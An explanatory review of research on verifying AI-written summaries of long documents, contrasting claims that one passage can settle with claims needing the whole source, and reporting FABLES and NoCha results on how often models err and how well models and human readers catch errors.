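# Unfaithful claims in AI summaries that only the whole source document can confirm or refute

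## Claims one passage can settle and claims that need the whole document

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. People often use one to summarize documents they have no time to read, such as contracts, inquiry reports, scientific papers and novels. A summary can be far shorter than its source, the document being summarized. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) had five models summarize 26 books, most of them recently published. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the summaries about 600, a ratio of roughly two hundred to one. If the source fits into the model's input, the model can read it all at once. Otherwise the usual method is hierarchical merging, in which the model summarizes the text in chunks and then merges those summaries in stages until one remains.

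People mostly read a summary to avoid reading the source, so they can't easily notice where the two differ. Many assume that claims about a whole document, such as its message, its trend or a character's development, are both the hardest to check and the most often wrong. A study can support one of these assumptions without testing the other. Testing either requires care in deciding what counts as a single claim and how much of the source that claim depends on.

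A summary is faithful if the source supports what it states, even when the source is wrong. A summary that silently corrects a mistake in the source is therefore unfaithful. A claim is unfaithful if the source either contradicts it or offers no support for it. Koreeda and Manning (2021) made this distinction in *ContractNLI*, a collection of 607 nondisclosure agreements, by asking whether each contract entails a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

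Under the usual standard, which Zhang, Feng and Zhou set out in *Averaging Bias* (2026), one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They found that people who give a summary a single overall label do not seem to apply this standard, and tend to accept a summary that is mostly right. In four widely used datasets, they picked out summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. An annotator reread a sample of these against the sources and confirmed that 61 of the 78 disputed sentences were unfaithful. The flagged summaries made up 2% to 40% of those labelled faithful, depending on the dataset, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but these results are a good reason to judge a summary piece by piece. *LongSumEval* (2026) describes a way to do this for long documents, which is to turn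 the summary's claims into questions, answer them from the source, and check whether the answers agree.

A summary can be split into claims, each a statement that a checker can judge on its own. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to do this, using names in place of pronouns and keeping enough detail about time, place and cause to make each claim specific. GPT-4 split one summary sentence about the novel *Divine Rivals* into two claims: that Iris Winnow and Roman Kitt fall for each other through letters, and that neither at first knows who is writing back. In a sample of 20 summaries, only 3.8% of the sentences were entirely missing from the claims, and most of those were generic filler. But a list of claims doesn't show what a summary leaves out or overemphasizes, so a summary can mislead even when every claim in it is faithful.

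### Evidence scope

Checking a claim may take one line of the source or most of it. In *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) formally define the evidence needed to support a claim. A group of passages from a given set fully supports a claim if the passages together entail it. The group is a minimal evidence group if it does so with as few passages as possible and none of them redundant. A claim can have several such groups, and any one of them is enough to confirm it. In their example, two of three passages carry the same information, so either one, combined with the third, fully supports the claim.

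Li and colleagues considered only support and left contradictions for later work. Checking summaries also requires rejecting claims, and one passage may support a claim that another passage overturns. The evidence scope of a claim is therefore the smallest set of passages that confirms or refutes it, provided that nothing elsewhere in the source overturns the result. A local claim is one that a single sentence or continuous passage can settle. A whole-document claim can be settled only by combining or surveying material from across the source.

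Nobody can be certain that nothing elsewhere overturns a passage without reading the rest of the document, so if a local claim required that certainty, every claim would need the whole document. It is more useful to treat the proviso about overturning as a fact about the source: if one passage settles the claim and no other passage in fact interferes, the claim is local, whether or not the checker can be sure of it. Evidence scope then describes the part of the document that contains the evidence, which can be much smaller than the part a cautious person would have to read. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, a test of whether models can tell true from false claims about novels. They had readers sort a sample of claims by scope (a sentence or two, one passage, or the whole book), but did not try to mark where in the book the evidence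 was, since a hint before or after it might also bear on the claim and escape the reader's notice.

### Three sorts of whole-document claim

Some whole-document claims combine a few passages that are far apart. For example, a contract clause may let the recipient of confidential information share it with its "Representatives", and whether that includes outsiders depends on a definition that can be pages away and may list professional advisers. In Koreeda and Manning's agreements, the relevant evidence was in separate places for 28% of the contract-and-statement pairs where the contract gave an answer. These claims are probably the easiest whole-document claims to check, because the passages are few and the judgement is often simple once a checker has them side by side. Even Koreeda and Manning's own model, small by present standards, located scattered evidence about as well as continuous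 evidence when it saw enough of the surrounding text.

A handful of passages is not enough to check a claim about frequency, trend or absence. The words to look for are "always", "mostly", "increasingly" and "never". For example, no single entry in a politician's diaries can show that the politician increasingly avoided the subject of the war. To check that claim in a summary, a reader needs early entries, late ones and enough in between to rule out a fluke. For a claim of absence, there is no passage to point to at all. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sorted the reasoning in about 24,000 claim checks and put recognizing missing evidence in a separate category from combining several pieces of information.

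Other claims interpret the whole document, such as claims about a theme, a motive, a character's arc, or a report's overall conclusion. Someone checking these claims weighs passages more than she searches for them. The people who judged claims for Kim and colleagues had read the books beforehand. One could tell right away whether a claim about a novel's treatment of colonialism was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another said that for claims about style and intent, an accurate citation would be the entire book. So a claim can be hard to document without being hard to judge, at least for someone who has read the whole document. Unlike a count, though, an interpretation leaves room for two careful readers to disagree.

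Whether one passage can settle a claim depends on the source as well as the claim. One passage is enough for a claim about a motive if a reliable narrator states the motive outright, and for a claim about a ten-year trend if the source has a table with all ten figures.

### Confirming is not the mirror image of refuting

In Kim and colleagues' study, a summary of R. F. Kuang's novel *Yellowface* claimed that Patricia Liu finds out about the sale of her daughter's manuscript and confronts June, who sold it. The annotator rejected the claim because Patricia never confronts June. If the novel had contained the confrontation, a reader could have confirmed that part of the claim by pointing to a page. To establish that the scene doesn't exist, a reader has to search the whole novel or remember having read all of it.

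The reason is logical and applies outside fiction too. "X confronts Y" asserts that at least one such event occurs, so one passage can prove it, but disproving it requires checking the whole document. The reverse is true of "X never confronts Y". A concrete claim about an event may therefore need only one passage to settle if it is true, but require the whole document if it is false. This makes it hard to sort claims by scope before checking them, because the scope can depend on whether the claim is true.

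Refuting an invented detail does not always require the whole document, because the source sometimes contains a fact that contradicts it. Another claim in the same study placed a gathering at Victor's house, but the book places it at Helen's, so one passage is enough to refute the claim. A checker can find such a passage when the model has replaced a real detail with an invented one, but not when it has simply added an event.

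Karpinska and colleagues' scope labels fit this pattern only weakly. Readers thought that 47.1% of the false claims needed the whole book, against 38.0% of the true ones. With 121 claims of each kind, that is a difference of eleven claims, and the researchers describe the two distributions as comparable. Their design may also hide part of the effect. The writers made each false claim by changing a detail of a true one, forming a minimal pair, so the book would usually contain a fact that contradicted the false claim. This need not be the case for false claims in model-written summaries.

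A single exception refutes a claim that something "always" happens, just as it refutes a claim that something "never" happens. Confirming or refuting a claim that uses "mostly" or "increasingly" generally requires reading the whole document, and so does checking an interpretation. These differences affect spot-checks, in which a reader picks a few claims and looks up the passages they seem to rest on. A spot-check works well for confirming events that happened. When it turns up nothing, the reader can't tell whether the event is missing from the source or described in words she did not search for.

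### When a later passage overturns an earlier one

A passage that plainly states a claim may still fail to settle it. Koreeda and Manning describe what they call negation by exception, as when a contract forbids disclosure to any person but an exception permits disclosure to employees. The exception often follows in the same sentence, but it can also appear elsewhere, sometimes pages away. Such distant exceptions affected 7% of the pairs they examined and 44% of the documents. Their best model's accuracy, averaged over the two possible answers, fell from 0.85 without distant exceptions to 0.45 with them. The model dates from 2021 and there were few test cases, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight.

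Writers of narratives do something similar on purpose. *Distinguishing Revision and Delayed Elaboration in Incremental Narrative Interpretation* (2026) separates later information that contradicts the reader's earlier understanding (revision) from later information that only fills in what was vague (delayed elaboration). With delayed elaboration, a checker who reads only the early passage can't tell whether a claim is true. In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, the chapters set in 1966 leave it uncertain who fathered Emily Sparrow's child, and near the end a man named John admits to being the grandfather of that child's daughter. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models that Karpinska and colleagues tested, rejected the true claim that John was the father, on the ground that the text never states this explicitly.

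Claims about something the document later revises are more likely to mislead a checker, because the earlier passage supports the wrong verdict. Typical cases are a lie that is later exposed and a figure that the writers later correct. A checker who finds an early sentence that matches the claim almost word for word has good reason to stop there, even though the claim is unfaithful. Models can also be misled by such passages. GPT-4o correctly judged a claim about Laura McHugh's thriller *Safe and Sound*, but part of the evidence it cited was a statement that is a lie within the story.

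Giving a model the entire text may not remove the problem. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested what happens when one statement in a text corrects another. In eight of nine models, the original value still influenced later predictions after the correction. This suggests that a model can read a correction without fully taking it into account. But this influence doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, and most of Ding's work concerns single sentences, so extending the result to a 300-page report is a guess.

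### A worked example

Suppose a city has offered free bus travel for three years, and evaluators have written a ten-section report on it. Section 1 gives the aims, section 2 the method and the name of the auditor, and section 3 the cost. Sections 4 to 8 each cover one district. Section 9 lists suppliers and corrects the accounts, and section 10 gives the recommendations. A model's summary of the report makes these five claims.

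| Claim in the summary | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme cost £4.2 million. | One sentence with that figure, if no other section changes it | One sentence with a different final figure | Unfaithful: section 3 has £4.2 million, but section 9 corrects it to £5.1 million |
| The firm that audited the scheme also supplied its ticket machines. | The auditor's name in section 2 and the supplier's in section 9, read together | The same two passages, if the names differ | Faithful: the names match |
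| The transport director met the drivers' union. | One sentence anywhere that records a meeting | A search of all ten sections that finds no meeting | Unfaithful: no section mentions one |
| Complaints about late buses rose in every district. | All five district sections | One district where complaints fell or held steady | Unfaithful: they fell in the fourth district (section 7) |
| The evaluators judged the scheme a success overall. | Findings and recommendations, weighed together | The same material, weighed together | Unfaithful, though open to argument: they advise ending it in three districts of five |

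A reader with ten minutes to check the summary looks up the cost and finds £4.2 million in section 3. She sees in the first district section that complaints rose there, and in section 10 she finds a sentence praising the scheme in the two districts where it worked. She has now accepted three unfaithful claims because a real passage seemed to support each one. The claim about the union meeting is harder for her to judge. A search for "union" finds nothing, but the evaluators might have written "staff representatives", so she cannot tell whether to reject the claim or keep looking. If the meeting had taken place and the evaluators had recorded it, this would have been a local claim and perhaps the easiest of the five to check.

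### How researchers automate and score the checking

Most automatic checkers follow one of two designs. In retrieve-then-verify, a search program fetches the passages most similar to the claim, and a model judges the claim on those alone. In whole-text prompting, the model gets the claim and the entire source. Kim and colleagues tried both. Their main retrieval set-up gave the model five passages of at most 256 tokens each, about 1% of an average-length book in their collection. A sample like this cannot show that something never happens. In the bus example, a search for the cost might well return section 3 and miss the correction in section 9.

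Good scores on existing tests are little reassurance that a checker can handle claims that need the whole document. Rao and Callison-Burch examined nine common datasets for claim checking and found that most of the reasoning involved finding a passage and matching it to the claim, and much less involved combining information across sentences. They based this on reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini and discarded the cases, roughly one-fifth, where its answer disagreed with the official label. That may have removed some of the harder claims, so the imbalance could be smaller than it looks. When they trained a small checker, its most frequent mistake on general claims was to accept a claim because its words overlapped with the source's. A checker could easily make the same mistake when a claim matches a passage that another part of the document overturns.

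This research often uses two scores, F1 and pair accuracy. F1 combines the share of a checker's flags that are correct with the share of all errors it finds, and it is high only if both are high. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unfaithful. A checker that approves every claim is right 90 times, but its F1 for unfaithful claims is zero. A checker that flags eight claims, four of them correctly, has an F1 of about 0.44. Pair accuracy applies to minimal pairs of one true and one false claim, and it counts a pair as correct only if the checker accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. Random guessing scores 25%. A checker that always answers "true" scores zero, although it gets half of the individual claims right.

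## FABLES: readers check AI summaries of 26 recent books

Paying people to read long books just to check summaries would cost too much, so Kim and colleagues looked for people who had already read them. They recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, asked which recent books they had read, and bought electronic copies of 26 of those books. Most are romances, fantasies and thrillers, and one, David Grann's *The Wager*, is history.

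All but two of the books came out in 2023 or 2024. A model may have been trained on a famous novel and other people's summaries of it, so a test on classics would partly measure recall of training data. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from memory with summaries they wrote from the full text. Having the text usually helped, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and some other classics, the summaries from memory were often rated higher. The ratings came from models, so they are uncertain.

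In February 2024, five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, producing 130 summaries. GPT-4 split these into 3,158 claims. Each reader judged all five summaries of a book in random order, using the text and a keyword search, which took about 11 hours per book. Readers gave each claim one of four labels: faithful, unfaithful, partial support (the book supports only part of the claim) or can't verify. They also quoted passages as evidence for all but 107 claims and commented on each summary as a whole.

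### How often the claims were wrong

| Model | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

All five models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models. The row for Claude 3 Opus leaves out two books for which the model refused to merge two partial summaries that did not seem to belong to the same story. GPT-4 still split the refusals into claims, and counting those claims lowers Claude 3 Opus's share of faithful claims to 89%.

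Across the five models, readers accepted 77% of the claims, rejected 8% and found 13% partly supported. If one unsupported part makes a claim unfaithful, nearly a quarter of the claims were either unfaithful or impossible to confirm. Even when 91% of claims are faithful, a summary of 23 claims contains about two with something wrong. Readers labeled every claim faithful in only four of the 130 summaries (the paper elsewhere gives five), and Claude 3 Opus wrote none of those four.

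Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this study with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), which reused materials from 22 of the books. It had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 write new final summaries from the old chunk summaries, then used a different method to extract 734 claims. About 14% of the claims were not fully supported. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figure was 12%, whereas Kim and colleagues' readers had declined to label 28% of the same model's claims faithful.

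GPT-3.5 Turbo is unlikely to have improved that much between the two studies. A more plausible reason is that Metropolitansky and Larson split the summaries into smaller claims, about 33 per book instead of roughly 25. One of their claims is that Altha, a character in Emilia Hart's *Weyward*, is accused of murdering John Milburn. The matching claim in the original study also included how he died, what the villagers believed about it and that they lacked evidence, and longer claims like this have more details that could be wrong. The two studies also labelled claims differently, and the newer one carried over old verdicts for 48% of its claims. The percentage of faithful claims is therefore a poor way to compare studies, though it can still be used to rank models within a study.

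The evidence for newer models is only indirect. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on a scale of 1 to 5. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness. This suggests the problem persists, but an average rating can't be converted into a share of wrong claims. In *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4, summarized 150 novels. The researchers matched the summaries to the novels' text and compared them with Wikipedia's summaries, but did not have readers check each claim.

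### What the unfaithful claims were about

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 unfaithful claims by subject, after setting aside 42 that they could not code without asking the readers for more detail. A claim could get several labels, so the shares in the first column below seem to be out of about 320 labels, not 205 claims. The other columns show how readers refuted each type of claim.

| Subject of the claim | Share of labels | Direct evidence | Indirect reasoning | Subjective judgement |
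|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character, place or relationship | 38.6% | 39.4% | 48.8% | 5.5% |
| Event | 31.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 3.0% |
| Cause, effect or motive | 11.2% | 30.6% | 61.1% | 5.6% |
| High-level: theme, setting or narrative style | 11.2% | 16.7% | 55.6% | 16.7% |
| Introspection: thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7% |

In the few remaining cases the reader needed information from outside the book.

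States and events make up 70% of the labels, so most of the errors were fairly concrete. In one summary of *Divine Rivals*, Roman Kitt's father presses him to join the family business. The reader objected that the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job.

These types don't reliably indicate how much of the book a reader needs to check a claim. A claim about a relationship may rest on one line ("they are married") or on how two people treat each other over 400 pages. The reasoning labels are more relevant, but they don't isolate the errors that needed the whole book either. Across all types, 50.2% of the errors needed indirect reasoning. Kim and colleagues used that label both when a refutation took more than one step and when the reader argued that nothing in the book supported the claim. Only the second case necessarily requires knowledge of the entire book, since a refutation with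 several steps may draw on a single page. The 50.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many errors needed the whole document.

According to a separate coding of the objections, readers argued in 80.6% of cases that the book contradicted the claim, directly or by implication. In the other 19.4%, they objected only that the book didn't support it. About 41% of the objections to GPT-4 Turbo's claims were of this second kind. Its summary of *Six Scorched Roses*, a fantasy about a woman named Lilith, added an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator, a political activist on Twitter and a businessperson on Facebook, none of whom is in the novel. The model had apparently built the subplot from a mention of the author's social media accounts at the back of the book. As with the missing confrontation in *Yellowface*, no sentence in the book contradicts the claim outright.

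High-level errors differ most from the rest. Direct evidence refuted 16.7% of them (6 of 36 labels), against 46.5% of event errors (47 of 101). Six is a small count, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so wide a gap. An example shows why the two types differ. One summary described Curtis Sittenfeld's *Romantic Comedy* as non-linear and full of flashbacks, and the reader replied that the narrative is largely linear. That reply is decisive, but no single page proves it. Readers also relied on subjective judgement far more often for high-level errors than for event errors.

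This is decent evidence that a wrong claim about theme or style is harder to refute by pointing to a passage, but not that such claims are wrong more often. Kim and colleagues did not sort the faithful claims by type, so their study gives no error rate for high-level claims or any other type. The rate depends on how many of the 3,158 claims were high-level. Suppose each of the 36 high-level labels belongs to a different claim. If a tenth of all claims were high-level, about 11% of those were unfaithful, well above the 6.5% average for the errors they coded. If a quarter were high-level, the rate was below 5%, and high-level claims were unfaithful less often than the rest.

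Comparing the five models doesn't settle it either. In the paper's full lists of claims for *Divine Rivals*, none of the 22 claims from Claude 3 Opus is about the book's themes, while every other model's list has at least one that is. Readers called 38.5% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral vague or generic, and none of those by Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, seems to have made the fewest sweeping statements. Perhaps that is part of why it did well, or perhaps it was just the better model in both respects.

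The coding also left out the 417 claims that readers marked as partly supported, well over one and a half times as many as the unfaithful ones. A summary that names three themes and gets two right would likely be marked this way. So the sample of 205 may contain fewer broad errors than the summaries did, though this is a guess because the partly supported claims weren't coded.

### What the lists of claims leave out

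Some broad statements never reached readers because GPT-4 left them out of the claims. In a sample of 20 summaries, it omitted 14 of 371 sentences (3.8%). Twelve were generic, such as "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters", and two held minor details. Kim and colleagues regard the loss as harmless, and they found no sign that it had led readers to criticize a summary unfairly. That seems right for most purposes. But at the same rate, the full set of 130 summaries would have lost nearly 80 generic sentences, which is a lot compared with the 36 high-level errors the readers found. Broad statements got less checking than specific ones, although many of the lost sentences were probably too vague to be wrong.

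Splitting a summary into claims can also remove the point its details were meant to support. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* puts the bond between Iris and Roman at "the heart of the story" and cites their secret wedding and his letter as reminders of what they are fighting for. The list of claims includes the wedding and the letter but omits the statement about the heart of the story. A reader working through the list checks these two events, each of which one chapter could confirm, but never has to decide whether the book is mainly about this relationship.

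A summary can also put true claims in the wrong order. Readers complained about chronology in a third of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and in 62% of those by Mixtral. In one summary of Kate Goldbeck's *You, Again*, a proposal came too late, after events that should have followed it or that belonged elsewhere. To spot this error, a reader has to know where several scenes fall in the book. Omissions were more common, and readers noticed them in 52% to 85% of summaries, depending on the model. The summaries most often left out key events, and less often themes. These complaints don't affect the percentages of faithful claims.

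A comment on the whole summary can also be misleading. In the sample entry that Kim and colleagues published with their data, a reader marks a claim as unfaithful because it calls Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* the first book in its series, when it is the second. But the same reader's overall comment describes the claims as factual. This resembles the averaging that Zhang and colleagues found in single labels for whole summaries.

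### Knowing that a claim is true without being able to prove it

Readers found broad claims easier to judge than to document, either because good quotations were scarce or because too many would fit. One reader found some claims so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have fit, and she felt she could have recited the entire book.

Even for specific claims, the quotations were often weak evidence. Kim and colleagues compared readers' reasons for rejecting claims with the passages those readers had quoted, and only about half of the cases had evidence for every part of the reason. When evidence was missing, it was usually because the reader had found nothing in the book for or against the claim. Quotations that convinced the reader would often not have convinced someone who hadn't read the book. The claims use full names, but novels often use "he" and "she", so a quoted line may not show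 whom it is about. Some quotations would have had to run for pages to be clear on their own.

The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each claim with only the quotations that the reader had chosen. For *Romantic Comedy*, the model caught every unfaithful claim but also rejected about four in five of the faithful ones. The readers had based their verdicts on the whole novel, and the quotations contained only a small part of it.

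A citation attached to a broad claim in an AI summary therefore deserves modest trust. It may show that the claim has some basis in the text, but someone who hasn't read the book can't tell from the quotation whether the passage is typical of it.

### How far two readers agree

If readers judge broad claims from a general impression of the book, their judgements might vary from person to person. To test this, Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books and compared labels on 115 claims. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of them. Most claims are faithful, though, so two people would agree most of the time even if each assigned labels without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

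kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.621, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 77% of the claims. Statisticians usually call a kappa of this size substantial.

Even with this level of agreement, the readers may have disagreed a good deal about errors. Suppose each reader had objected to 15 of the 115 claims, and 10 of these were the same. They would agree on 105 claims, or 91.3%, and kappa would be about 0.62. These numbers match the published figures, though the real pattern may have been different. In this example, the second reader confirms only two-thirds of the first reader's objections. The check covered two of the 26 books, and the ten or so disagreements are too few to show whether broad claims caused more of them than concrete claims did.

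In a second check, the researchers tested whether readers contradicted themselves. For five books, they compared the first and last summaries a reader had judged and found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning. Readers had given both claims the same label in all 46 pairs. Their judgments were evidently stable, but a reader who misunderstood a book could make the same mistake each time.

*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found less agreement, even though its texts were much shorter. Three people judged each sentence in summaries of 32 amateur short stories. All three gave the same label to 73% of model-written sentences and 76% of human-written ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Three people agree less often than two, but if there were only two labels, 73% agreement among three people would mean roughly 82% between any two of them, still below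 the figure for the novels.

Subbiah and colleagues identified four causes of the disagreements. The rarest was interpretation, for instance when a summary states outright what the author left open. The most common was loose wording, where a summary's phrase overlaps in meaning with the story's but can also be taken another way. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote a set of claims to remove the ambiguity, the share on which all three people agreed rose from 36% to 57%.

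However, they also treated sweeping remarks, such as that a story is about love overcoming obstacles, as commentary that is neither faithful nor unfaithful. Kim and colleagues had no such category, so their readers had to judge these remarks like any other claim. Both choices are defensible, but a study that exempts thematic remarks can't find errors in them and will probably report higher agreement.

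### Models as checkers

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could reproduce the readers' verdicts. They used seven of the shorter books and only the claims that readers had labelled either faithful or unfaithful, which left 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. Leaving out partly supported claims makes the task easier than real checking, which has to deal with them.

GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.17 on the unfaithful claims when given no text from the book. It scored 0.25 with five passages chosen by BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, and 0.26 with the readers' own quotations. With the entire book, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58, the best result.

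In the published counts, Claude 3 Opus found 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims (59%) and raised 31 false alarms, so 57% of its 72 flags were correct. These rates combine to an F1 of 0.58. Its overall accuracy was 92%, only slightly better than the 90% it would have scored by approving all 723 claims. GPT-4 Turbo found 28 of the unfaithful claims and raised 48 false alarms, which made it less accurate than approving everything.

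In the example where two readers each object to 15 claims and agree on 10 of them, scoring one reader against the other gives an F1 of 0.67. Claude 3 Opus might therefore have been closer to a second human reader than it appears from its score of 0.58. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from invented numbers and the readers also had to label the partly supported claims.

GPT-4 Turbo missed at least 24 of the 28 errors that Claude 3 Opus missed, so combining their flags would have found at most four more errors while adding false alarms. There are also signs that models may be poor at checking their own summaries. GPT-4 Turbo flagged only 3 of 124 claims from its own summaries, although readers had found 17 of the 124 unfaithful. It flagged claims from GPT-4 at a much higher rate. These numbers are too small to justify more than caution about having a model check its own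 work.

Of the unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus missed, 75% required indirect reasoning, compared with 62.8% of all the unfaithful claims in the seven books. If each claim had only one reasoning label, the model found about half of the errors that required indirect reasoning and nearly three-quarters of the others. This fits the idea that models have more trouble with errors that rest on scattered or missing evidence, but the difference comes from 69 claims, and some of it could be due to chance. The researchers also reviewed the model's mistakes and found other sources of error. The most common were information outside the narrative (23.1%), common-sense reasoning (20.5%) and confusion between characters (12.8%).

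A simpler possible explanation for the weak retrieval result is that five short passages provide very little evidence. When Kim and colleagues lengthened the passages, the scores improved but stayed below those for the whole book. Metropolitansky and Larson later found that retrieval scored higher than the whole book on their version of the data. Their retrieval system gave GPT-4o fifteen chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, together roughly a quarter of an average book. Based on their published precision and recall, its F1 on claims that were not fully supported was about 0.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book scored about 0.32, and GPT-4.1 Mini about 0.28. GPT-4.1 Mini approved nearly every claim and caught only 18% of those that were not fully supported.

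This result shows that whole-text prompting is not automatically better, though not that retrieval is the better design, because the two set-ups used different models as judges. Much of the original gap may have arisen because BM25 supplied so little text. The best results came from Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, which traces a claim back through the partial summaries to the book. At each stage a model reads the sentences in small batches and selects those relevant to the claim. The more accurate setting of the method had an F1 of about 0.73. Tests on six of the books suggest that most of the gain came from having a model select the evidence, since tracing did not help when an ordinary similarity search selected it instead.

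Smaller models still struggle with the task. For *LongNovel* (2026), annotators labelled errors in summaries of novels in two languages, with texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that current models are not good enough at finding such errors. However, they tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the study does not show how well the largest models now do.

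## NoCha: true and false claims about novels, sorted by how much of the book they need

Kim and colleagues could test models on only 69 unfaithful claims, and they did not label those claims by scope (how much of the book is needed to check a claim). Karpinska and colleagues had readers write the claims instead. Their test, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), has 1,001 minimal pairs about 67 books, each with one true claim and one false claim. Readers also labelled a sample of the pairs by scope.

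NoCha's writers made half of the claims false, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often whole-document claims are wrong in real summaries. It only provides evidence about how hard such claims are to judge.

Sixty-three of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics such as *Little Women*. Nearly all are novels or story collections. They average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000. Twenty-three people who had read the books, most of them hired through Upwork, wrote claims about events and characters. They were told to include some truth in the false claims and not simply swap in a random name, because models struggled most with partly true claims. In about 30% of the pairs, though, one of the two claims came from a model, in some cases from the summaries that Kim and colleagues had collected.

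### Why both claims in a pair have to be right

The NoCha project page gives a pair of claims about Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character named Nusis can't work out what type of portal a key opens, despite her professional skills, while in the false claim she can. In both, the key came from a wooden chest belonging to Rona. According to the reader who wrote the claims, Nusis fails because the object is actually a cure for a poison, not a key.

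One of the tested models rejected both claims. It rejected the true one on the mistaken ground that the key did not come from Rona's chest, but it did not object to the chest when it judged the false one. Pair accuracy gives the model no credit, whereas scoring each claim separately would give it one out of two and make its correct answer look like a sign that it had understood the episode.

Karpinska and colleagues gave each model the whole novel with one claim at a time, and asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict. GPT-4o had the best overall result. It judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, but it got both claims right in only 344 of the 617 pairs (55.8%). It got both wrong in 15 pairs and gave the same verdict to both claims in the other 258, accepting both in 134 and rejecting both in 124.

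GPT-4o judged both claims in a pair correctly slightly less often than the 58.8% expected from two unrelated answers with the same success rates. If it had either understood an episode or not, its correct answers would mostly have come in pairs. Its 77% score on single claims therefore greatly overstates what it had worked out from the book.

Claude 3 Opus came second with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro third with 48.1%. The five open-weight models all scored below the 25% that guessing would give. The models did not all judge the same pairs, because the Gemini models refused to process about half of the claims, probably for copyright reasons, and some books were too long for GPT-4o. On the 354 pairs that all six closed models judged, GPT-4o still led, with 58.2%.

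The models also tended to make different kinds of errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both claims in 398 of 937 pairs, while Claude 3 Opus more often accepted both. Most claims in a real summary are faithful, so a model that rejects claims too readily will raise mostly false alarms. This problem is probably smaller than NoCha suggests. Claude 3 Opus rejected 18% of the true claims in NoCha but only about 5% of the faithful claims in Kim and colleagues' test, although it caught a similar share of the errors in both (65% and 59%). True claims that people write to be tricky seem harder to confirm than the ordinary true statements in a summary.

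### How much of the book the claims needed

Four readers each labelled the claim pairs from two books, 121 pairs in total, by how much of the text was needed to check them. They could choose one or two consecutive sentences, a passage of up to three or four paragraphs, or information scattered through the text. If the two claims in a pair had different labels, the wider one applied to the pair. Of the pairs, 12.4% needed a sentence or two, 39.7% needed a passage and 47.9% needed the whole book.

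The whole-book label covers both claims that combine two sentences from distant chapters and claims that require checking every chapter. Only one reader labelled each book, so we can't tell how much two readers would agree on a claim's scope.

Comparing the labels within each pair gives stronger evidence than the overall shares do that refuting a claim tends to take more of the book than confirming it. The published percentages imply that both claims needed the whole book in 45 pairs and only one did in 13. In 12 of those 13, it was the false claim. If a claim's truth were unrelated to how much of the book it needs, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But only four readers labelled the claims, so one person's habits could explain part of the split.

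### Whether whole-book pairs were harder for models

The table shows pair accuracy for each scope. The top row pools the six closed models. The other rows are for GPT-4o alone, first with the entire book and then with excerpts retrieved by BM25 for each claim.

| What the model was given | A sentence or two | One passage | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire book (six models) | 59.8% (49 of 82) | 47.6% (101 of 212) | 41.6% (104 of 250) |
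| Entire book (GPT-4o) | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 64.7% (22 of 34) | 47.7% (21 of 44) |
| 5 excerpts (GPT-4o) | 46.7% (7 of 15) | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 25.9% (15 of 58) |
| 25 excerpts (GPT-4o) | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 43.8% (21 of 48) | 29.3% (17 of 58) |
| 50 excerpts (GPT-4o) | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 45.8% (22 of 48) | 41.4% (24 of 58) |

Scores in the top row appear to decline steadily as claims need more of the book, but the counts are misleadingly large because they include results from several models on the same pairs. The 82 results for sentence-level pairs come from only 15 different pairs, so one very easy pair could be counted up to six times, raising the score.

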